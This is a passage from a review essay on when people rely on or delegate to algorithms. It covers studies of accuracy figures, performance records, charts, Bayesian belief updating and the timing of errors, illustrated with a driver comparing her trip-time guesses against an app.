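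After seeing their own scores, the managers delegated more and the students relied on the algorithm less. Much of this difference is probably because many of the managers had overrated themselves, while the students seem to have underrated themselves. To predict whether such feedback will increase or reduce delegation, a designer could first ask people to guess their scores.

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) asked people to guess their own scores and then tried to correct the wrong guesses. In the experiment, 249 people answered multiple-choice logic questions, saw an AI system's answer to each, and could change their own. The AI was right on four of every six questions. After six questions, participants guessed how many of their final answers were right.

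People who overestimated their own scores had switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for those who guessed their scores correctly. They also got fewer answers right, 45% compared with 61%. Copying the AI every time would have given them 67%. Part of the accuracy gap comes from how the groups were formed, because someone who guesses four and scores two counts as an overestimator, whatever caused the low score. The difference in switching is better evidence that overestimating oneself goes with underreliance on the AI, though it doesn't prove that one causes the other.

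Some participants then did a four-question tutorial that gave the correct answers and explained their mistakes. Among those who had misjudged their scores, the average misjudgment fell from 1.7 questions to 1.1, but their use of the AI did not improve. The overestimators' accuracy rose from 46% to 51%, which could be chance, while the underestimators' accuracy fell from 73% to 55%. He et al. suggest that the underestimators discovered they were better than they had thought and began to feel superior to the AI.

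Luck could explain much of this. People who score higher than they guessed have often been lucky, and they usually won't be as lucky on the next six questions. The underestimators' scores fell to about 57%, the average for all participants, and the overestimators' scores rose towards it. He and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy on the second set of questions between people who had done the tutorial and people who had not. To show that the tutorial harmed underestimators, one would have to compare them with underestimators who did not take it.

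The tutorial also made the AI look worse than it was. The researchers had set it to be wrong on two of the four tutorial questions, but it was wrong on only a third of the others. A participant who concluded from the tutorial that the AI was right half the time would have had good reason to rely on it less.

### Choosing for someone else

People may want to earn their own reward, but this motive should disappear when the reward goes to someone else. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) had 149 participants at a German university solve ten visual logic puzzles. Each participant then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would determine a third person's payment. The agent was another participant for some and an algorithm for others.

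Before choosing, participants saw a histogram of the agent's performance. In the human version, it showed how the other people in the session had done. In the machine version, it showed how often the algorithm had failed in a series of trial runs. The researchers had programmed the algorithm to perform exactly as well as the people in the session, so any difference in delegation would come from whether the agent was a human or a machine.

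The delegation rate was 46% among participants offered a human agent and 56% among those offered the algorithm. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.28). With so few participants, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 percentage points in the human's favour to about 26 in the algorithm's. A strong aversion to the algorithm is therefore unlikely in this setting, but a preference for it is quite possible.

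The choice depended much more on how participants thought they had done. Each additional error they believed they had made raised the odds of delegating by about 50%, and these beliefs tracked their real errors. Overall, 51% delegated, which is roughly the share expected if the worse-than-average participants had delegated and the rest had not.

These participants behaved much more sensibly than the students who ignored a far better aid. Perhaps they took more care because the money was someone else's. They may also have found it easier to accept an agent only as good as the average participant, because nobody had to admit that the agent was much better than they were. An experiment could separate these explanations by offering a much better agent and varying who gets the money.

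Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, had roughly 9,000 Americans choose between pairs of imaginary decision-makers, so the participants' own work was not part of the comparison. Some respondents chose who should decide whether defendants go free before trial, and others chose who should decide whether applicants get bank loans. Each respondent judged ten pairs, and about a third always saw a human against an algorithm.

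The display showed three figures for each decision-maker. In the bail version, these were the percentage of defendants who committed a crime after a mistaken release and the percentages of white and minority defendants wrongly jailed. The loan version showed the default rate and the percentages of white and minority applicants wrongly refused. The researchers drew the figures at random from the same ranges for humans and algorithms, so neither was better on average.

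Respondents nevertheless chose the human more often, by about 54% to 46% for bail (7.6 percentage points) and 52% to 48% for loans (4.3 points). Bansak and Paulson estimate that, other things being equal, an algorithm needed a crime rate 8 points lower than a judge's to be chosen as often. They describe the average preference for humans as small to moderate, and say that better performance can outweigh it. But 8 points means 80 more crimes for every 1,000 defendants, which is a lot to accept in order to have a human judge.

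This preference gave the human a roughly fixed advantage. A given change in the algorithm's figures affected respondents' choices about as much as the same change in a human's, so they did not hold the algorithm to a stricter standard. This agrees with the experiments in the previous section that compared reactions to human and machine errors.

The average also combines groups that chose differently. In the bail version, about a third of respondents said that real-world algorithms are both fairer than humans and better at keeping crime low, and they chose the algorithm 56% of the time. About 40% said that humans are better on both counts, and they chose the human 63% of the time. Republicans favoured the human judge by 12.7 points and Democrats by 4.5.

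People seem to have combined the displayed figures with what they already believed. This is partly reasonable, because three percentages leave out a lot, and a voter might doubt that an algorithm would do as well in practice as it did in the figures. However, respondents also rated the humans' performance in the experiment itself higher, although humans and algorithms performed equally well on average. Some of the preference for humans therefore seems to be a mistake in judging the figures, with the same results rated higher when they were a judge's.

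Respondents' stated priorities were a poor guide to the figures they used. When asked directly about bail, 26% named fairness between racial groups as their top priority, while 20% named a low rate of wrongful detention. But removing a 20-point racial gap in wrongful detention affected their choices no more than lowering both groups' rates by 3 points. The display showed each group's rate but not the gap, so respondents had to calculate it themselves. Bansak and Paulson found that respondents who spent longer on the survey, or who had a college degree, did not give the gap more weight. Displaying the gap as its own figure might still have affected respondents' choices.

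These were opinions about imaginary cases, and participants lost nothing by choosing badly. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), participants delegated to one of two AI agents, called Data-AI and Prompt-AI, so they could not favour themselves or another human. Most participants (82%) chose the agent that they expected to do at least as well as the other. The remaining 18% chose the agent that they expected to do worse, which appears to be an intent error.

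But their expectations were often wrong. People who chose Prompt-AI believed on average that it was better, when it was worse. People who chose Data-AI were right that it was better but greatly overestimated by how much. An accurate record of both agents could help correct mistakes like these.

### Why someone might knowingly choose the weaker performer

Some people feel they ought to rely on themselves. In the soldier experiments, 24 participants with a human aid (44%) gave such a reason for keeping their own decisions, compared with 9 with an automated aid (17%). One wrote that earnings should depend on "how well I did or didn't do". The feeling was more common when the aid was a person, so it is not an objection to machines. It also suggests one reason people might delegate more readily when the money goes to someone else.

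People also like to be in control. In the shape-picking experiment in the first section, people gave up money to keep choosing for themselves. Dzindolet and colleagues offer weaker evidence. Among participants whose aid had made about as many errors as they had, 71% justified keeping their own decisions by saying that they would earn no more by switching. The researchers infer that relying on oneself gives an illusion of control, but the choice can be explained without one, because someone who expects to earn the same either way loses nothing by keeping her own decisions.

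Habit can have the same effect as a wish for control. Dzindolet and colleagues describe experiments by Lee and Moray in which participants ran a simulated orange juice plant for two hours a day over three days. They could run each of its three subsystems by hand or leave it to the automation, and could easily switch between the two. They rarely switched within a session, even after a subsystem had failed. A person who starts doing a task by hand may continue long after the machine has the better record, without ever deciding against using the machine.

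People can care about how a decision is made as well as how accurate it is. Dargnies and colleagues asked 744 people in the role of workers whether a human manager or an algorithm should decide between them and a rival for a job. The share choosing the algorithm rose from 47% when it took gender into account to 59% when it did not, and the increase was similar for men and women. The workers had seen no performance record for either the manager or the algorithm, but their choices suggest that some people would accept an algorithm that is less accurate than a human, or refuse one that is more accurate, because of the information it uses.

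In the puzzle experiment, choosers also received less blame for a failure if they had delegated to the algorithm. The people whose payment was at stake could reward or punish the person who had chosen for them, and they set the amounts in advance for each possible outcome. They gave a reward worth €0.85 on average when the chooser's own answer failed, compared with €1.30 when the chooser had delegated to the algorithm and it failed. Delegating to a human agent made no detectable difference.

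Feier and colleagues conclude that people can shift blame onto a machine but not onto another person. The evidence is thin, because the result for the machine only just reached significance (p = 0.041) and was one of four such comparisons. Participants also did not seem to use the machine to shift blame, since they were not significantly more likely to delegate to the algorithm than to a person. If the effect is real, people whose decisions affect others have a reason to delegate to a machine even when they would do better themselves.

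Concern for reputation can have the opposite effect, although none of these experiments measured it. Two doctors might use a diagnostic program that is right 90% of the time, with only one of them skilled enough to catch some of its mistakes. If both always follow the program, their hospital cannot tell which is more skilled. The weaker doctor then has a reason to overrule it occasionally to look skilled, even if most of those decisions turn out to be wrong. If she already knows how accurate the program is, showing her its record again would not change what she does. She would have less reason to bluff if the hospital also tracked how often she was right to overrule the program.

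## Do summary figures and case-by-case records lead to different choices?

Seeing a summary figure for a machine's accuracy usually doesn't make people follow the machine less, even when the figure makes clear that the machine errs. More detailed records have had less consistent effects. In one series of experiments, a detailed record weakened people's preference for a machine's advice but a summary did not. The reason is still uncertain.

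### One record in three formats

Suppose the driver and her app each predict how long 20 trips will take, and she writes down how far off each prediction was. She could display the results in at least three ways.

| Format | What the driver sees | What is hard to see |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Average miss: app 4 minutes, driver 7 minutes | The worst misses, and the trips on which she beat the app |
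| Case by case | Misses in minutes, app first: 3/8, 5/2, 1/7, 4/12, 2/9, 13/5, 4/5, 3/11, 6/4, 2/6, 5/7, 1/10, 9/4, 4/8, 3/5, 5/3, 2/12, 1/9, 3/7, 4/6 | Which of the two is better overall, and by how much |
| Chart of averages | A dot at 4 minutes for the app and a dot at 7 for the driver, each with a bar for uncertainty | How much the misses vary from trip to trip |

The summary is quick to read, but it depends on choices that the driver may not know about. If a prediction counts as correct when it is within 5 minutes of the actual time, the app scores 85% and the driver 35%. With a limit of 10 minutes, the scores for the same 20 trips are 95% and 85%.

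She could work out these scores from the list, but few people would bother. The app's 13-minute miss is easy to notice, whereas its advantage on 15 of the 20 trips is spread over 15 entries. One benefit of the list is that, if it also named the destinations, she might notice that the five trips on which she did better were all in her own district. The original algorithm-aversion studies used lists of this kind.

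Format can affect judgment even when the information stays the same. In *Does Evidence Presentation Format Affect Judgment?*, participants predicted marathon runners' finishing times from each runner's age, earlier results, training and motivation. They saw these facts in one of eight formats: a table, a brief text, a longer biographical story or one of five kinds of bar graph. Both the accuracy of their predictions and the weight they gave each fact varied with the format. The study did not test records of an adviser's errors, but format probably affects how people judge those too.

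### What an accuracy figure does

The simplest way to show performance is a single percentage. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2019) asked online workers to judge whether each of 20 hotel reviews was genuine or fake, with 80 workers using each version of the screen. Workers without help were right 51% of the time, close to chance, while the machine was right 87% of the time. Workers who saw the machine's answers were right on 62% of reviews, and those who were also told it was about 87% accurate were right on 75%.

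Lai and Tan then changed the stated accuracy to 70%, 60% or 50% without changing the machine's answers. Workers followed the machine only slightly less when the figure was lower. Even those who read that it was 50% accurate followed it more than workers who saw no figure. This makes little sense, because 50% accuracy on a question with two possible answers is no better than guessing.

Some workers saw a longer statement, which added that 50% accuracy "means that it is correct 5 out of 10 times". They followed the machine about 10% less than workers who saw only the percentage, and about as much as workers who saw no figure. Lai and Tan conclude that frequencies can help people interpret accuracy figures, and cite earlier research in which frequencies conveyed uncertainty better than probabilities.

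I am cautious about this conclusion because the longer statement kept the percentage and added an explanation, and any explanation of the poor score might have had the same effect. Lai and Tan also tried the frequency wording only with the figures of 50% and 60%, so the experiment can't show whether frequencies make people rely less on a bad machine without putting them off a good one, as a useful wording would. The wording made workers less accurate here because the machine was much better than the statement claimed.

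A larger experiment did not find that low figures increase reliance. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019), 1,994 online workers predicted whether people at real speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. The workers gave an answer, saw a model's answer and could then change their own. Some read nothing about the model's accuracy, and others read that it had been correct for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the people in a large data set.

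To state different accuracies without lying, the researchers built four models that had those accuracies on 500 other speed daters but gave identical answers for the 40 in the experiment. During the first 20 predictions, workers who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its answer more often than the rest. Those who had read 60% or 70% behaved much like those who had seen no figure. Overall, the stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often workers switched.

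The results of the two experiments may differ because the hotel reviews were so hard to judge. People who are only guessing may welcome help from any machine with a stated accuracy. Many of the speed-dating workers could do better than guess. More than a third of those who read that the model was 60% accurate scored between 60% and 80% on their own first answers, so they had good reason to ignore it. The speed-dating workers had also committed to an answer before they saw the model's.

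Accuracy figures also affect how much people use human advice. *The Role of Expectations and Explicit Accuracy Information* (Cillo, Sessa and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from human experts, algorithms and systems that combine the two. Participants expected the combined systems to be the most accurate but did not use their advice more. Telling participants how accurate a source was increased their use of advice from all three, and they used the more accurate sources more, whatever their type.

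Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023) found an exception in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*. They were interested in managers, but their participants were members of the public, who imagined owning a house and estimated its value from photographs, basic facts and the sale prices of similar houses. Participants then saw an estimate from either an algorithm called eValEstate or an estate agent called Val Jones, and gave a final answer. Some also saw the adviser's accuracy rate, which was high but not perfect.

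When participants needed the value to decide whether to sell, seeing the accuracy rate made them give more weight to either adviser, the agent or the algorithm. When they needed it for a loan application, the rate still increased the weight they gave the agent but had a smaller effect for the algorithm. Aghazadeh and colleagues argue that people who expect to justify a figure to someone else examine an adviser's record more critically and hold imperfections against an algorithm more than against a person.

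Showing an accuracy rate may have had less room to increase reliance on the algorithm. Among participants who saw no accuracy rate, those filling in the loan application already relied on the algorithm more than those deciding whether to sell. In another experiment with the loan application, participants whose goal was to be objective favoured the algorithm over the agent more strongly than those whose goal was to be accurate. Someone who uses an algorithm to look impartial has less reason to care about its accuracy rate. This would explain the result without assuming that people judge machines more harshly for being imperfect.

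### Accuracy in testing and accuracy in use

A machine often comes with an accuracy figure from its developer's tests, and its users then see how well it does in their own work. Yin and colleagues studied what happens when the stated accuracy differs from the accuracy users observe. After the first 20 predictions, every worker saw a screen showing their own score and the model's, which was always 80%. They then made 20 more predictions.

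The developer's figure still affected how often workers switched to the model's answer, but much less than before, accounting for 1.4% of the variation. Even workers who had read that the model was 95% accurate agreed with it slightly more often after learning that it had scored 80%. If they had been comparing the model with its advertised accuracy, they should have agreed with it less.

Yin and colleagues think that workers compared the model with themselves. Only 3.4% of workers had matched or beaten the model's score of 80%, so nearly all of them had just learned that it was better than they were. Workers who had scored above the model's advertised 60% but below the 80% it achieved also switched to its answer more often after seeing the scores, by 11 percentage points if they earned a bonus for correct answers and 15 if they did not.

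This result also supports showing a human baseline, but Yin and colleagues looked for the explanation after seeing the data. Practice or tiredness could also have made workers follow the model more in the second half. Every worker saw the scores, so the study had no comparison group to rule this out.

Two more experiments varied how well the model did in the first half. In one, with 757 workers, the advertised accuracy was either 60% or 90%. This figure still affected reliance after the model had got every prediction right, but had no detectable effect after the model had scored 55%. In the other, with 1,042 workers, the advertised figures were further apart, at 50% and 90%, and affected reliance even after a score of 55%. The model's score in use affected reliance whichever advertised figure the workers had read.

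One group did react when the model fell short of its advertised accuracy. Workers who had read that the model was 90% accurate and then saw it score 55% did not switch to its answers more often, even if they had scored below 55% themselves. A large enough gap between advertised and actual accuracy seems to cancel the effect of workers learning that the model is more accurate than they are.

The workers in these experiments saw two summaries, one based on a large test and the other on 20 cases. They never found out which individual predictions were right, so the experiments don't compare figures with experience. The workers gave the small sample a lot of weight. Yin and colleagues say this is probably sensible when the model is used on cases very different from those in the tests, but it can also make people distrust a good model after an unlucky start. They recommend that designers show how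 uncertain a score is when it is based on only a few cases.

### Why might more detail weaken the preference for a machine?

*Algorithmic versus Human Advice* (You, Yang and Li, 2022) reports five experiments in which people received the same advice from what they believed was either an algorithm or a human. They mostly showed algorithm appreciation, meaning they trusted the algorithm more and followed its advice more closely. The study also varied whether people saw the adviser's past performance and how much of it they saw. A summary of the algorithm's prediction errors did not reduce either tendency, but a more elaborate presentation of the record did reduce algorithm appreciation.

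This is weaker than algorithm aversion. Algorithm appreciation is the difference between the weight people give to a machine's advice and the weight they give to a person's, so it can shrink while people still favour the machine. It can also shrink because people use less of both kinds of advice.

You and colleagues suggest that the detailed record took more mental effort to process and that this interfered with taking advice. Even if the effort affects human and algorithmic advice equally, as one might expect, it could narrow the difference in how much people use them. Suppose people give the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.45 and the human's a weight of 0.30, as in the photograph experiment by Logg and colleagues. If the effort of reading a long record makes them use a third less advice from either source, the weights fall to 0.30 and 0.20, which reduces the difference from 0.15 to 0.10.

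The rival explanation is that a detailed record makes individual errors stand out. An average error of 4 minutes sounds tolerable, but the driver might remember the 13-minute miss in her list. For this to reduce algorithm appreciation, people would have to judge a machine more harshly than a person for such misses. They would then give the algorithm's advice less weight, while giving human advice about the same weight as before.

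A simple experiment could test whether long lists of predictions reduce the use of advice because they take effort to read or because they make errors vivid. If effort is the problem, a long list of perfect predictions should also reduce the use of advice, and putting the average above a list should restore it, because people could skip the details. If vivid errors are the problem, a perfect list should not reduce the use of advice, and adding the average to a list with errors should help less, because the large errors would still be visible.

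Existing evidence gives the effort explanation some support. You et al. found less algorithm appreciation among people with a low need for cognition, meaning those less inclined to enjoy thinking hard. This evidence would be more convincing if the detailed record had affected these people the most.

Other results count against a simple version of it. In the hotel-review experiment, Lai and Tan gave some workers two similar reviews to read beside the machine's answer, one genuine and one fake. Reading them took more work, but these workers followed the machine more, and their accuracy was 70% instead of 62%. Highlighting words in the review also made people follow the machine more, even when the researchers had chosen the words at random. Extra material can evidently make a machine look more credible. None of this material drew attention to the machine's mistakes, which may matter.

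The evidence that vivid errors affect choices is weaker still. Experiments comparing reactions to the same mistakes by machines and people have mostly found little difference. In the stock-price experiment by Tse and colleagues, students gave the good algorithm slightly more weight when they saw its practice results as well as their own. In two preregistered studies reported in *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, Darrah, Cheung and colleagues gave participants feedback showing that an algorithm was good but not perfect. The researchers expected aversion, but participants still gave the algorithm's advice more weight than the same advice from a human.

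A third possible explanation is that people rely on an adviser's label when they know little else about the adviser. In the experiments by You and colleagues, the human and the algorithm gave identical advice, so people who favoured the algorithm were responding to its label. A detailed record gives people better information than the label does, so the preference should shrink if the two records are equally good. If this explanation is right, the detailed record made people more consistent in how they treated identical advice. The size of the preference doesn't show whether their final answers also improved, because that depends on how much weight the advice deserved.

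These experiments all tested how people take advice, so their results may not carry over to delegation. Harvey and De Baets, in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, describe two sets of studies that seem to contradict each other. When people forecast from facts about each case, such as an applicant's test scores, they preferred the algorithm before seeing any outcomes and human judgment afterwards. When they forecast the next values in a series, such as monthly sales, their preferences were reversed. But people chose between forecasts in the first set of studies and took advice in the second. That difference, rather than the kind of forecast, could explain the contradiction.

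### Charts of past performance

A chart might be as quick to read as a summary figure while showing more of the detail. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, tested one in an experiment on meal choices for people with diabetes. The 108 participants answered each of 20 questions three times: alone, after seeing an AI system's answer, and after seeing one of six further displays. For one group of 18 people, that display was a chart comparing the AI's performance so far with their own.

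The chart did not help people tell when to follow the AI. After seeing it, they were slightly worse at following correct answers and rejecting wrong ones, though the change could be due to chance. The paper's abstract lists the chart among the displays that significantly improved accuracy, but its results section gives a p-value of 0.092, which is above the usual threshold for significance. Trust ratings fell, but it is unclear whether the drop was significant, because the text gives a p-value of 0.10 and the table gives 0.03.

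With 18 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. Still, a chart of overall performance is unlikely to help much, because it gives people the same reason to follow the AI on every question and so can't help them pick out the wrong answers. The AI was right on 77% of the questions, and participants had trouble recognising the other 23%. Before any of the six displays appeared, participants who had started with the right answer abandoned it 46% of the time when the AI was wrong. Those who had started with the wrong answer corrected it only 42% of the time when the AI was right.

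A display of the AI's confidence in each answer did better. The 18 people who saw it became significantly more accurate and better at deciding when to follow the AI. Chen and colleagues suggest that the performance chart took too much mental effort, but the two displays tied for the lowest score of the six on their own measure of information load. More likely, the confidence display helped because confidence varied from question to question and gave some indication of which answers were wrong.

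In *Do We Use Relatively Bad (Algorithmic) Advice?*, Daschner and Obermaier found the same weakness in performance feedback in an online experiment on business forecasts. When they showed people how good the earlier advice had been, people used more of the later advice, including advice that was relatively bad. In a second experiment, they replaced the adviser's single number with a forecast interval, a range of likely values. This seemed to help people match their use of the advice to its quality, but less so when the intervals were less informative. For example, if an app predicts "30 to 34 minutes" for one trip and "25 to 60 minutes" for another, the driver has a reason to trust the first prediction more. If every range were 35 minutes wide, the ranges wouldn't help her decide which predictions to doubt.

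Intervals on a chart of past results can mislead people if they show the wrong kind of uncertainty. In the driver's record of 20 trips, the app's misses have an average of 4 minutes and a standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary, of 2.87 minutes. The usual 95% interval around the average extends on either side by

2.09 × 2.87 / √20 ≈ 1.34 minutes,

which gives a range of 2.7 to 5.3 minutes. The same calculation for the driver gives 5.7 to 8.3 minutes. The two intervals don't overlap, so a chart of them makes the app look like a clear winner.

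But these intervals show only how precisely the averages are known. To show how much single trips vary, the designer could leave out each forecaster's best and worst trip and draw the range of the other 18. That range is 1 to 9 minutes for the app and 3 to 12 for the driver, so the two mostly overlap. The driver was closer on a quarter of the trips, but someone who thought the gap in the first chart applied to single trips would expect the app to be closer almost every time.

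With 500 trips that varied as much as these 20, the interval around the app's average would extend only about 15 seconds on either side, while the spread of single trips would stay roughly the same. The driver needs the averages to decide whether to use the app's predictions for all her trips, but if she has a plane to catch, she also needs to know how late a single prediction might make her.

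## Does the timing of errors and answers matter?

People who use a machine see its results one at a time, so the order may affect how they react even though it doesn't change the average. The driver may react differently to a 13-minute error on her first trip than on her twentieth. How much her reaction should differ depends on how much she already knew about the app and whether the app could have changed between the two trips.

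### How much should one error count?

Suppose she expects the app to pick a good route 80% of the time. A simple way to express how firm that belief is, is as a number of earlier trips. If it is as firm as 8 good routes and 2 bad ones would have made it, another bad route gives 8 good out of 11, and her expectation should fall from 0.80 to 0.73. If it is as firm as 80 good routes and 20 bad ones would have made it, another bad route gives 80 out of 101, and her expectation should fall only to 0.79. For yes-or-no results like these, Bayes' rule comes down to

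change in expectation = (result − old expectation) / (trips behind the old expectation + 1),

where the result is 1 for a good route and 0 for a bad one.

An error should therefore affect a new user more than an experienced one, but the effect should not last long. After four good routes, the driver's estimate is back to 0.80 in both cases (12 out of 15 and 84 out of 105).

If the app stays the same, the order of its results shouldn't affect what she ends up believing. If she starts from 8 good and 2 bad, then gets 7 good routes and 3 bad ones, she ends at 15 good out of 20, or 75%, whichever came first. If the app may have changed, recent trips are better evidence of what it will do next. She can roughly allow for this by reducing the weight of everything she knew by 10% before adding each new trip.

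| Order of the ten trips | Her expectation if the app can't have changed | Her expectation if older results fade |
|---|---|---|
| Three bad routes, then seven good ones | 75% | 80% |
| Seven good routes, then three bad ones | 75% | 66% |

The 10% is only an illustration. The right rate depends on how often the app changes, and an update that replaced its model could make the old results almost useless. Under either calculation, she has no reason to count the early errors more heavily than the late ones once all ten trips are over.

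### How far people move

People seem to react to each new result less than Bayes' rule requires. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 US adults a simulated AI assistant for three tasks: spotting grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Participants did ten rounds of each task, and in each round they either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right.

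To measure how firm people's beliefs about the AI's accuracy were, Biswas and colleagues asked them before each task what they would think if its next answer was right and if it was wrong. Someone who starts at 80% and would drop to 73% after an error holds a belief as firm as one based on about ten trials. The researchers used these answers to calculate how much each person's belief should have changed after each actual result. Beliefs changed in the right direction, but only 0.52 times as much as they should have. At that rate, someone who should have dropped from 80% to 73% would drop only to about 76%.

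This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people typically overreact to a machine's mistakes. It also means that people are slow to give a good machine credit. But the true shortfall may be smaller than half, because the benchmark depends on answers to hypothetical questions. If people answered carelessly, the random errors would make their later reactions look weaker than they were. The main estimate used only the 3,430 updates that passed strict checks on those answers, but looser rules that kept up to 6,560 gave similar figures, between 0.47 and 0.49.

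Beliefs about the AI also carried over from one task to the next. People whose estimate of its accuracy was ten points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Part of this could come from optimists giving high numbers throughout. But the researchers randomised the order of the tasks, and people who had just seen the AI do well tended to start the next task with higher expectations, so experience must also have affected their estimates.

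Biswas and colleagues treat the carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated, but that seems too strict. The same assistant did all three tasks, so someone who knew nothing else about it could reasonably take its success at one task as weak evidence about another. The inference was misleading in this experiment because the assistant was nearly always right about pictures but usually wrong about grammar. People could make the same mistake if they were given a single accuracy figure for a system that does many jobs.

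These beliefs affected delegation. According to the published regression, believing the AI to be ten points more accurate raised the odds of delegating by about 21%, and being ten points more confident in oneself lowered them by about 14%. People who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of general trust in automation began each task expecting the AI to be about 8 points more accurate. Because people updated their beliefs so slowly, ten rounds are unlikely to remove that difference.

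### First impressions and recent results

*When Algorithms Err* (Kim, Yang and Zhang, 2023) reports two experiments in which the effect of a large error by a predictive algorithm depended on when it came. When people had just started using the algorithm, the error reduced their reliance on it substantially and persistently. After long use, the reduction was smaller and temporary. Under Bayes' rule, people with little experience of the algorithm should react more strongly to an error. The persistence is harder to justify, since a handful of good predictions should have made up for the error.

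Timing stopped having a significant effect when users had more control over how they used the predictions. One possible reason is that people who must accept or reject each prediction outright may give up on the algorithm after a bad start, whereas people who can partly use a prediction will keep using the algorithm and see it improve. This would agree with the pricing experiment by Normann and colleagues, in which people were more willing to choose an algorithm if they could overwrite its prices.

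Information about earlier performance might also reduce the effect of a bad start. It may have helped the algorithm recover in the flood experiment by Leffrang and colleagues, where participants saw error figures on the screen and so were in a position somewhat like that of the driver with 100 trips behind her.

Whether people form a first impression depends on whether they notice the errors. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, showed people 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods, each with a label from a simulated classifier. Nineteen labels were right and 21 were wrong. Some participants saw all the right labels first, and the others saw all the wrong ones first. About half of the 111 people in the analysis had studied entomology at university for at least a year, and the rest knew little or nothing about it. Participants rated their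 trust in the classifier after every five photographs.

Seeing the wrong labels first made no significant difference to the novices, who trusted the classifier and overestimated its accuracy either way. Nobody told them which labels were wrong, and they probably couldn't tell. The entomologists could tell, and those who saw the wrong labels first reported less trust on average.

That average is weaker evidence of a lasting first impression than it looks. An unbiased observer who reported the classifier's running accuracy at each of the eight ratings would have averaged about 80% if the right labels came first and 17% if the wrong ones did. Participants' estimates at the end are stronger evidence, because by then everyone had seen the same 40 labels. The entomologists who had started with the right labels still gave higher estimates of the classifier's accuracy.

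Their written comments show the same resistance to later evidence. Of the 28 entomologists who started with the right labels, 21 said their trust had fallen. Only 8 of the 27 who started with the wrong ones said their trust had risen, although the last 19 labels were all correct. Eleven said they had not trusted the system at all, and five said their trust had fallen. One noticed the improvement but found the early mistakes "too scandalous" to forgive. Participants never had to rely on the classifier, so the experiment can't show how long they would have refused its help.

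Nourani and colleagues cite a 2013 robot experiment by Desai and colleagues as earlier evidence that first observations affect how people treat machines. Biswas and colleagues cite 2021 work by Tolmeijer and others for the point that opinions keep developing afterwards.

In other experiments, recent results mattered more. In Germann and Merkle's Mannheim investment experiment, the latest returns mattered most. Studies of robots have had mixed results. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which a failure at the end of a task lowered trust more than one at the beginning or in the middle, and another, by Rossi and colleagues, in which severe errors damaged trust more at the beginning.

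Freel and colleagues then ran a test with 364 people, who played either military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children on social media. Each person reviewed 14 images with an AI classifier that either made no mistakes or wrongly flagged one harmless image as dangerous. The mistake came on the first image, the last image or one chosen at random. Timing affected how much people said they trusted the classifier, and the researchers warn that a designer could raise trust by making a session "end on a high note". This would work only if people gave extra weight to the latest results. Because the experiment split participants into 16 groups of about 23, it provides better evidence that order can matter than of how much it matters.

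Early and recent results can both matter for the same person. In *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024), students played 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against each other for money. The 88 players with an algorithm to help them made a first choice, saw its recommendation, and then kept their choice or switched. Always taking the advice would have raised a player's chance of winning a round from 31% to 35%, but players rejected it half the time when it contradicted their first choice.

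The more often the algorithm's advice was right in the first five rounds, the less often players rejected it in the other 45 (a correlation of −0.29). Early errors were associated with more rejection, though this association was not clearly distinguishable from chance until about the fifteenth round. Some of this may reflect how predictable the opponent was rather than first impressions. The algorithm worked by finding patterns in the opponent's play, so one that did well early probably had a predictable opponent and kept doing well, which gave the player good reason to keep following it.

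The result of the previous round also affected whether players followed the advice. Players who had just followed it and won rejected the next recommendation 21% of the time, compared with 33% for those who had followed it and lost. Yet one round provides very little evidence about an algorithm that adds 4 percentage points to the chance of winning. After a loss, players were more likely to reject the next recommendation if they could see that their own first choice would have won, which looks more like regret than a considered judgment of the algorithm.

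The experiments differ in too many ways to establish when early results influence people more than recent ones, but one pattern is plausible. Recent results seem to matter most when people choose again after every result, as the investors and the rock-paper-scissors players did, or give an opinion straight after the last one. First impressions seem to last when an early failure leads people to dismiss the machine and then pay less attention to what it does. Testing this would require placing the same error early or late, and asking some people for their decision immediately and others after many more cases.

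### Showing that a machine improves

A machine that improves makes most of its mistakes early. If early mistakes do lasting damage to trust, people will underrate such machines unless something draws their attention to the improvement. The original algorithm-aversion studies found that people also tend to doubt that machines can improve.

In *Watch Me Improve*, Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020) tested whether seeing an adviser's earlier forecasts makes people rely more on that adviser. Their 452 participants made forecasts for a possible bonus, with advice from either a person or an algorithm. Participants who had not seen the adviser's earlier forecasts relied about equally on the person and the algorithm. Seeing the algorithm make errors reduced their reliance on it, unless its forecasts visibly improved over time. Participants may have concluded that the algorithm could learn, or they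 may have responded only to its better recent forecasts.

A written record can have a similar effect. In one of seven studies by Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, 300 people chose whether a psychologist or an algorithm should assess someone's personality, with a chance of a $1 bonus for picking an accurate assessment. They learned nothing about the psychologist's record. What they read about the algorithm varied:

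| Record shown for the algorithm | Share choosing the algorithm |
|---|---|
| None | 26.7% |
| 80% correct | 50.5% |
| 60% correct in the first 3 months, 70% in the first 6 months, 80% in the first year | 66.3% |

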